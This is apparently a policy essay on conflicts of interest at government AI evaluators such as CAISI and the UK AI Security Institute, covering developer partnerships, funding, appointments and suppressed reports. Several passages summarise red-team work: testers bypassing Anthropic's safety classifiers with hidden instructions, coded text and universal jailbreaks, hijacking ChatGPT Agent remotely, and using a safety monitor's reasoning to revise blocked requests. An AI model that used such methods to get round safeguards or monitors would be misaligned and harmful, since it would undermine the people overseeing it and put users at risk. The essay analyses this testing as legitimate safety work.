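The unfairness in this example comes from the three tests that nobody ran on firm A's model. Nobody falsified or misread anything, and another laboratory could repeat all nine tests and get the same results. Even with the full logs that the Network recommends, someone would have to compare the two lists of tests to notice the omission. The omission also puts firm A's customers at risk, because if a disgruntled employee had planted a backdoor in A's model, this evaluator would not have looked for it.

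The rule with 300 fixed prompts mostly avoids this problem, since both firms face the same prompts. The danger is greater when an agreement sets a broad duty, such as "no dangerous hidden behaviour", and leaves the evaluator to decide what to look for, or when the evaluator chooses which companies to investigate. CAISI's mandate gives it more reasons to examine Chinese models, but doesn't by itself prove that its published tests of them were unfair.

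### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

Britain at first separated safety work from industry promotion more cleanly. The AI Safety Institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). That mission does not mention supporting an industry. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had also looked for new uses of AI in the public sector and tried to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) reported that the institute took on the safety research and testing while the other work stayed in DSIT.

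Both halves were still in the same department, however. DSIT's remit was to drive economic growth and make Britain a science and technology superpower, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. The government linked the institute more closely to that aim in February 2025, when it announced the change of name in a press release called *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with an agreement with the developer Anthropic about using AI to help the economy grow. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* repeats the government's reasoning that the institute would raise public confidence in AI, so more people would use it and the economy would grow. This reasoning treats growth as a hoped-for result of AISI's work, not as an instruction to its testers.

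The government broke up DSIT in 2026 and divided its responsibilities among the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (government page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the AI Security Institute's government page.

The move took AISI out of a ministry for technology and growth, but its new host, the Cabinet Office, also has an interest in the industry. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says the reorganisation was meant to make the centre of government an "engine room for driving economic growth". Raconteur reports that the Cabinet Office also shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic firms such as Isomorphic Labs. If the fund invested in a company that AISI tests, AISI would be evaluating a firm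 its own department had helped to finance. The department would then have a stake in that company's success, which is a stronger interest than a general wish for growth.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the EU AI Office both enforcement and promotion tasks. The Office's main job is to implement and enforce the AI Act, which includes investigating possible breaches. Its additional tasks include supporting trustworthy AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union". The Commission describes a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks.

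The Office's mandate contains the other kinds of clause in milder forms. The Office monitors AI markets, helps to prepare requests for technical standards, and promotes "the Union approach to trustworthy AI" abroad. Promoting that approach means advocating a way of governing AI, whereas CAISI must defend American technology against other governments' rules.

The Office's conflict of interest is actual, because it already helps the Commission prepare decisions about companies. Two features of the decision make this conflict milder. The Office investigates general-purpose models whoever made them, and asks no separate questions about foreign ones. Its duty to support AI also covers only "trustworthy" AI, so a company that plainly breaks the safety rules has little claim to its help. A European company that narrowly fails a test is a harder case, because the Office may have been supporting it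 the year before.

South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, is the most explicit about helping its country's companies. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's work as evaluating risks and also as "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness and expand globally". The government had planned a narrower form of help. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* listed three goals for the institute, one of which was to help domestic companies with safety. Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024 gives the institute a legal basis, and the US International Trade Administration describes the act as a framework to advance national competitiveness while ensuring ethical standards and public trust.

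The institute's first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said at the opening that it would support local companies "rather than working as a regulatory body". Kim had just returned from the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco, and told reporters that talks there with European AI safety officials had covered ways to help Korean firms get regulatory exemptions when they enter the European market (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). It is unclear whether he wanted lighter rules for these firms or wanted Europe to accept proof that they had complied with Korean law. Countries often accept each other's tests to make trade easier, and there is nothing improper about asking. Still, the head of an evaluator was using a meeting of evaluators to seek market access for companies his institute might have to test.

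### Whether honest testing is good promotion

If Kim wanted Europeans to accept Korean tests, Europeans would first have to trust those tests. This need for trust is the best argument for combining promotion with testing. Buyers abroad often can't examine a model themselves, so a trusted result helps a company sell to them. If an evaluator passes bad models, buyers will stop relying on its results, and the country's good models will lose that advantage. An evaluator that wants its industry to prosper should therefore test honestly.

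In 1988, Congress linked precise measurement to success in world markets. British ministers made a related claim in *AI Security Institute*, a DSIT statement to Parliament. They argued that a deep understanding of AI would keep people safe and also make them the first to benefit from the wealth it brings.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, credits NIST's success to keeping politics away from science. It argues that a neutral NIST serves American leadership because other countries adopt the standards it helps to build, but warns that NIST could lose its neutrality by evaluating AI systems. If evaluating models puts that neutrality at risk, declaring that a Chinese company has broken an agreement would put it at much greater risk.

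The argument works well for firm A when buyers can find out that a test was wrong. Suppose that wrongly passing A's model would bring American industry $1 billion in extra sales, and that exposure would cost it $10 billion because buyers would stop trusting NIST. An evaluator that cared only about sales would do better by being honest if the chance of exposure were above 10%. The chance may well be that high for a measurement that other laboratories can repeat. It is probably much lower for a choice between two defensible readings of a 2% failure rate, because there is no definite error to expose. The sales also come sooner than the loss of trust, and a different minister may be in office by then.

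The argument mostly fails for firm B. Foreign buyers have a reason to punish an evaluator that passes bad American models, because they might use one, but they have less reason to punish it for being too harsh on B. Some of them lose a product they might have liked, and American companies may gain the sale. Buyers who learned of the unfairness might trust the evaluator less in general, but an evaluator can be unfair to foreign companies and still be quite reliable about its own country's products.

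Firm B's government would certainly notice the unfairness. But if it never intended to buy American models, it would have no purchases to withhold, and would have to protest or leave the agreement.

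## Partnerships between evaluators and developers

In a developer partnership, a company gives the evaluator access to its models and usually takes part in joint research. Some companies also contribute money or help with a government's plans for economic growth. Firm A is in a stronger position than firm B's government because it has unreleased models that the evaluator wants.

Testers have used this access to find serious flaws, which the companies then fixed. But an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill and helps to improve its safeguards has reasons to judge that company leniently. The evaluator also has to test companies differently if it has no partnership with them.

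### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to them with its British counterpart. The institute was therefore both a tester and an adviser from the beginning. According to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the testing should happen at the national level and added, "US needs to continue to lead!"

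In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's mandate to promote American industry has therefore affected the terms on which it tests American companies, although NIST did not say which terms changed.

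According to NIST's outline, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research. Testers can work on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements are also meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition".

NIST's announcement leaves out who decides whether to publish a result, whether a company can review a report first, and how either side can end the agreement. CAISI could reasonably let firm A check a draft for trade secrets and factual mistakes, but not delete the 2% failure rate. If firm A could leave at a week's notice, it could stop an investigation that was going badly for it. Outsiders who don't know the terms can't learn much from the absence of a critical report, since CAISI may have found nothing or may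 have agreed not to publish what it found.

An executive order of June 2026 added a second, partly classified arrangement. National security officials decide which models have hacking abilities above a secret threshold, then ask participating developers to give the government those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners" (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it.

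The White House finalised a voluntary AI testing framework in August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

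### Cooperative research agreements

NIST has a standard contract for joint research with outside organisations, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It used a CRADA template for the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group it announced in November 2023. NIST has since renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and added innovation and investment to the group's aims, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

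NIST's agreements with developers may not be cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST called the 2024 ones memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones "agreements". The law on CRADAs is still a useful guide to what Congress allows a federal laboratory to promise a company. GovInfo publishes the text as *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*.

Under a CRADA, the laboratory and the company can both contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but only the company can contribute money. The laboratory can use that money to hire people for the project, and they don't count towards the agency's usual staffing limits. These terms show that Congress designed CRADAs for research partners and didn't consider that one partner might evaluate the other. They don't show that CAISI has taken money from a developer.

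The law also favours American businesses. A laboratory director choosing partners must give preference to business units that are located in the United States and agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director must also consider, "as appropriate", whether that foreign government lets American organisations make similar agreements. Firm B could still get a CRADA, and its American subsidiary might qualify for the preference. Congress understandably wanted American taxpayers to benefit from research they had paid for. In a compliance system, though, a company's access to the evaluator would depend partly on where it makes its products and on its government's trade policy.

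The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner company. The laboratory's director may also protect information that the research produces for up to five years, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. This applies only to information that would have been confidential had the company supplied it.

Suppose CAISI tested firm A's model under a CRADA and an attack worked in 6 of 300 attempts. Firm A's description of how its filters work would probably be a trade secret. The six successes came from the test, but NIST might decide that they would have been confidential if firm A had reported them, and withhold them for up to five years. By then firm A would probably have replaced the model several times. The director doesn't have to withhold test results like these, so much would depend on the director and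 the terms of the agreement.

The rules on inventions could also make it harder for other evaluators to repeat a test. If a laboratory employee invents something under the agreement, the company must be given the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government keeps its own right to use the invention. But if CAISSI and firm A developed a patentable method of testing safeguards, an evaluator in another country might need firm A's permission to use it.

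Congress requires agencies that use CRADAs to review their standards of conduct for conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when present or former employees negotiate licences or agreements with the agency. If an agency can't resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose legislative changes to Congress. These rules address individuals who might profit, but they do little when the whole institution has an interest, such as when an evaluator wants to keep a partner.

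### The British memoranda

Britain has published its broader agreements with three developers. They are DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). None is legally binding. Each combines AISI's work with the government's plans for using AI and helping the economy.

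| Company and date | Work with AISI | Public services and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | AI tools to help people find government information and services; support for start-ups and universities |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible expansion of the existing partnership, with more sharing of technical information | AI in government and business; a possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres |
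| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to its most advanced models, joint research and exchange of information | A possible version of its Gemini model for government and another based on England's school curriculum; priority access to scientific models for British researchers |

The combination means the department could lose more than access to models. If AISI declared that Google DeepMind had broken an international agreement, the company might become less keen to build the school version of Gemini or help set up automated laboratories. Officials could think of this without any threat from Google DeepMind. DSIT and OpenAI also gave faster economic growth as a purpose of their whole partnership.

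Of the three memoranda, only Google DeepMind's mentions organisational conflicts of interest. In it, the parties state that they don't intend to do anything that could create such a conflict "in relation to any future procurements", and that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. These are sensible promises to rival suppliers, but they don't address firm B's question of whether AISI can fairly judge a company that its own government hopes to work with in schools and laboratories.

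In the memorandum's defence, it creates no financial commitments, and AISI could report a flaw without breaching the agreement. Its 36-month term also gives AISI some reason to expect continuity. But the agreement is voluntary, and within a year the government had broken up DSIT, the department that signed it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind that provides for shared access to data and ideas and for joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of the first subjects is monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before answering. Scientists often review the work of past co-authors without being thought dishonest, but universities and journals commonly ask recent co-authors to stay out of formal judgements. AISI would find that hard if its whole team had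 worked with the company.

All three memoranda are with American companies or, in Google DeepMind's case, a British laboratory with an American owner. These partnerships considerably weaken the argument that Britain, with few frontier developers of its own, can judge neutrally between American and Chinese developers.

### What access has bought

Testing a finished product often doesn't show what the underlying model can do. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a power station, a tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have given useful instructions. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models from its partners and others, including advanced models that were still unreleased.

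Some of the best evidence for the value of partnership comes from work that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025. Whittaker summarises the findings in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop its Claude models from giving dangerous help. The testers got past the filters with hidden instructions and coded text. They also found "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and automated the search for better attacks. Anthropic changed the system's design in response.

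CAISI also found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can do tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent remotely during a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent to make biological weapons. For this work, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models trained to help without refusing, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. With that reasoning, testers can see which part of a request triggered the monitor, change that part and try again, whereas ordinary customers see only that the request failed.

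The repairs made users safer, and firm A would have had less reason to share its filters' inner workings with an evaluator it expected to accuse it. However, the published accounts come from the partners themselves, and nobody ran the same search with an outside team to see how much less it would have found. The accounts also describe cases where the evaluator found a flaw and the company fixed it. Independence is harder to maintain when the company disagrees that the flaw matters and wants to release the model anyway.

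Developers withhold a good deal even from evaluators they partner with. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* criticised AISI's tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because the testers had no direct access to weights or training data. It also warned that the government might be "overplaying its level of access", since the arrangements are voluntary and the tests don't certify that a model is safe. This criticism is compatible with the deep access that OpenAI gave, because a company can let AISI use a special version of its model without handing over the weights.

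### How evaluators come to depend on companies

The simplest form of dependence is that a company can stop cooperating. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its AI. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models. Meta had stayed out for almost two years after the first agreements, which suggests that a large company could also leave.

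Adding partners reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one of them. The US AI Safety Institute had two partners and would have lost half of them if one had left, whereas CAISI has five and would lose a fifth. The loss would be much more serious if the departing company had the strongest models or if the others followed it.

A government can also pressure companies not to leave these partnerships. The Trump administration was pressing Meta to join in the same year that it blocked two of Anthropic's models. Doolpa (2026) suggests that CAISI evaluations could become a condition for selling AI to the government. An American company might therefore need CAISI's goodwill as much as CAISI needs its models. But the White House and the Commerce Department control this pressure, not the evaluator, and they may care more about good relations with a company than about one test. If the law required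 companies to provide access, they could no longer threaten to leave, though the evaluator would still have its other ties to them.

#### Advice and shared test methods

An evaluator that helps to repair a safeguard faces what auditors call a self-review threat. Suppose AISI tells firm A how to change a filter, firm A follows the advice, and the 300-prompt attack still works 2% of the time. AISI must then decide whether a safeguard it helped to design has "withstood" the attack, and a strict answer would reflect badly on its own advice. Giving such advice differs from pointing out a fault and leaving the company to fix it, but the two are hard to separate in practice because a detailed description of a fault often implies the repair.

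Companies also help to design the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop evaluation frameworks, datasets and workflows with CAISI. Microsoft says it will apply what it learns directly to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems. This is reasonable and should benefit its customers. Microsoft's engineers also know things about attacks on AI products that government testers might take years to learn.

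But shared test data could distort a comparison with a company outside the partnership. Suppose that 200 of the 300 prompts in the compliance test closely resemble a dataset that firm A helped to create, and that firm A has trained its model to refuse all of them. The attack succeeds on 2 of the other 100 prompts, so its overall success rate is 0.7%. Firm B has never seen the dataset, and the attack succeeds against its model 2% of the time on both sets of prompts. If the agreement sets a limit of 1%, firm A passes and firm B fails, even though their models are equally resistant to attacks that are new to both companies.

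#### Money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems safe and keeping their behaviour in line with what people intend. AISI says the programme started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and that later additions brought the total to £27 million. Its listed backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside governments and charities. AISI tests models from some of these companies.

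OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant funds more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed and doesn't influence how the programme selects projects. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also provided computing resources, and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter was on the advisory board at the start, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

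OpenAI's grant is too small to make AISI dependent on the company. It equals about 9% of one year of AISI's estimated budget and goes to outside researchers, so losing it would shrink one programme without stopping any tests. Still, it matters that a company AISI tests has helped to expand a programme that AISI's managers are proud of. AISI could reduce this concern by having another public body run the grants, but it would lose some influence over alignment research.

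#### People and political support

Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister in 2023, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which examines former ministers' new jobs, found no suggestion that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the role. He had met Anthropic only once in a small setting, at a round table, and planned to give the pay to charity. Still, the committee's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) recognised a reasonable concern that the appointment could seem to offer the company unfair access and influence.

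It therefore barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, starting contact with the government on the company's behalf or advising the company on government contracts. These limits expired in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office. A separate ban on using privileged information has no end date.

Sunak did not run AISI's tests, and he took the job more than a year after leaving office, so we can learn little about the testers from his case. Their situation may be more delicate, because someone who can break a frontier model's safeguards has skills that frontier developers want. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it. Banning such moves would make it harder to recruit good testers, since many people with the right experience gained it at these companies or will want to work there later. A shorter ban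 for people who have just evaluated a particular company would hinder recruitment less.

Developers can also help an evaluator by lobbying for its budget. If firm A's lobbyists helped to pass the House bill that would raise CAISSI's funding, CAISSI would partly owe the increase to a company it tests, even though firm A had given it nothing. Firm A could also help to cut that budget later. Firm B's government could reasonably ask what firm A had told members of Congress about the center, although it would be perverse to want companies to oppose better funding for an evaluator.

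### Different terms for firm B

Without a partnership, an evaluator usually has to wait until a developer releases its model. According to Doolpa, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, four days before it announced the three new American agreements. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's help because the company had published the model's weights.

In some ways this gives the evaluator more freedom than a partnership does. It can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes and retrain it to remove the refusals. DeepSeek can't withdraw the weights after an unfavourable report or demand to see a draft. American partners seldom give their testers so much control. But the evaluator has no confidential documents about how firm B built the model and no engineers to ask about odd results. It also can't easily warn firm B about a flaw before the model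 reaches the public.

If firm B keeps its weights private, the evaluator may have to use the model like any other customer, through an account that firm B can close. The evaluator then depends on both firms for access, but only firm A has promised to provide it.

The difference in timing can make two equally careful companies look different. Suppose firms A and B each build a model with 20 flaws. The evaluator has deep access to firm A's model and finds 12 flaws before release, which firm A quietly fixes. The evaluator tests firm B's model from the outside after release, finds 4 flaws and publishes a report. Firm B fixes those 4. The public has read about 4 flaws in firm B's model and none in firm A's. Firm A's model has 8 flaws left and firm B's has 16.

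Firm A's model is now safer, and an evaluator would be right to say so. But that does not show that firm A was the more careful developer, because the evaluator helped it find three times as many flaws. If an agreement sets a standard for models on the market, only the final state of each model should count, and firm A passes fairly. Firm B's government will still object that the evaluator helped one of the firms it was judging.

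The evaluator could offer firm B the same help. For CAISSI, that would mean improving the products of a rival's industry, which is hard to reconcile with its instructions. Firm B might also refuse because of CAISSI's intelligence work. Publishing every flaw in both models would treat the firms more equally, but publishing before the flaws were fixed would help attackers, and firm A might stop sharing its models.

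Some compliance tests need very little of this access. If the rule covers models on the market and specifies 300 prompts, the evaluator can send them to firm A's and firm B's products as an ordinary customer would, provided neither company recognises the tester and gives it a specially cautious version. The evaluator could then make its case without using the partnership or its confidential knowledge. Rules about backdoors, or about dangerous abilities that safeguards normally block, are much harder to check from outside. For those, the evaluator would want the cooperation that firm A gives it now, and would need it from firm B as well.

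## Political control over appointments, publication and reporting

Governments, like companies, can influence a national evaluator. The government appoints the director, decides what the staff may publish and decides whom they answer to. These powers make a mandate to promote industry a more serious problem. Suppose a tester concludes that firm A's 2% failure rate breaks the agreement, but a minister wants firm A to win export orders. A minister with no power over the evaluator can only complain, but one who can replace the director, hold back the report or see the draft first may prevent the tester's conclusion from becoming the evaluator's finding.

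In 2026 the Trump administration reportedly used its powers over appointments, publication and reporting at the American center. There is no evidence that it did so to protect an American company, and it acted against one in the year's most dramatic episode.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that Burns was still going through onboarding when it "decided to move in a different direction". According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the White House stepped in, four days into his tenure,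 partly because of its antipathy toward the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then designated it a "supply-chain risk".

Burns's work at Anthropic was a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. He had been on its technical staff since December 2024 and would have overseen tests of its models, which auditors would call a familiarity threat. But the usual remedy is to keep such a person out of cases about the former employer, and the department didn't give this conflict as its reason. It also didn't treat experience at a developer as disqualifying in general, since the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

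Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He may well have been less conflicted than Burns in his ties to developers. He resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the department's statement in April had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but ABC News reported on November 8 that it still hadn't.

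As acting head, Raman may be freer than someone hoping to be made permanent, because he already has a bigger job. But he also has to consider the rest of NIST when deciding whether one report is worth a dispute with the department.

Nobody has connected either departure to a particular test result. The danger for a compliance finding is indirect, because anyone who takes the job will know that the White House may remove a director over a link to a company it dislikes. The director also has no statutory term of office, because Congress has not written the center's duties into law.

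### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the June 2 executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing for the government's own use.

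Government bodies also seem to have competed for control of testing. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the executive order divided testing among several national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The security concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help someone repeat the attack. That would justify withholding methods and perhaps some scores. It doesn't justify withholding everything, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from being told that a firm kept the rule. The length of the pause also matters, because a report delayed by six months may describe a model that few people still use. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6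 by the end of June 2026.

#### Reports that came out anyway

The center continued to publish some work. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On July 23 the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and general guidance on testing and handling incidents. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

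After the June order, however, the list shows no assessment devoted to an American model. American models appear in the reports on Chinese models, but only for comparison.

The order can't be the whole cause, because the difference predates it. Before June, the center had published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models under the name CAISI, but the list they appear on had no comparable report on an American model. The center described flaws it had found in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, but presented that work as successful cooperation. The last pre-release test on the list dates from when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute.

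Confidentiality may partly explain why the center treats reports on Chinese and American models differently. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so a report reveals little that others with enough computing power couldn't learn from similar tests. American developers show the center confidential material, under agreements that may limit what it can publish. But secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing about American models that are already on sale. Another, more political explanation is that reports on Chinese models suit the government's message. Commerce Secretary Lutnick greeted the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that the United States still led. The available evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, and officials may simply have relaxed the order for some reports in July.

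Selective publication would be serious in a compliance system, whatever the motive. Suppose an evaluator tests ten domestic and ten foreign models, and three in each group break the rule. If it publishes only the foreign results, the public learns of three breaches, all by foreign firms. Repeating the published work would not reveal the bias, as with the unequal lists of tests.

#### The questions from Congress

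Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that open findings help American researchers and companies, and he praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

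Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked for the specific justification for removing both directors, blocking reports and deleting a web page, and he wanted answers by September 1. According to Transformer, the page had described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the department took it down in May without explanation.

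His chief complaint was that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan called for this where appropriate. If he is right, the restrictions also spared Chinese developers some embarrassment, which is hard to explain if the aim was simply to hide American faults and publicize Chinese ones.

Letters like these make it harder for an administration to withhold a report unnoticed. But both focus on Chinese models, which is unsurprising. A member of Congress gains more from demanding a critical report on a Chinese firm than on an American one, which may employ people in the member's state.

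### Staff who answer to the White House

The evidence about the third power, control of the reporting line, is thinner. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news website The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that story, the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns lost the job and before Cairncross helped order the pause in publication.

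The Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8 relies on different sources and describes a less formal arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

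The two stories may describe the same arrangement at different stages, or a plan that officials only partly carried out. Together they make it likely that the White House now directs some of the center's work, although the center is still formally part of NIST. Neither story cites a written order or explains whether Kratsios and Cairncross can change a report.

The White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Others told the Associated Press that closeness could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside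 the White House's AI power center* notes. A center with better access to the White House might at least have been consulted properly. The point about money is weaker, since Congress appropriates the center's regular budget and the White House can only ask for more.

Prominence helps an adviser, but a body that judges companies under an international agreement needs to be able to reach its conclusions before anyone with an interest in them can intervene. If firm B's government learned that the testers reported every week to an office charged with keeping America ahead in AI, it would trust their verdict less, however well funded they were.

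Still, an evaluator with close ties to political leaders can continue to publish. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the British prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, yet it has kept publishing. Whether officials can stop a report seems to matter more than how close the evaluator is to the head of government. Some members of Congress want to write the center's role into law or move the center elsewhere, partly to protect it from political pressure.

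### When the government turns on firm A

So far firm A has looked like the likely beneficiary of political control. In June 2026 a real American company had the opposite experience.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could get past the safeguards. The next evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

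Anthropic and the administration give conflicting accounts of what led to the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the US government and AISI had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. Anthropic also says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable. An administration official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company knew someone could defeat the safeguards and released the model anyway.

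Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but there was disagreement about what this meant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but if its tests are right, a rule that condemned Fable for this behaviour would also have condemned its competitors.

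CAISI's own tests of the model seem to have had little effect on the decision. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

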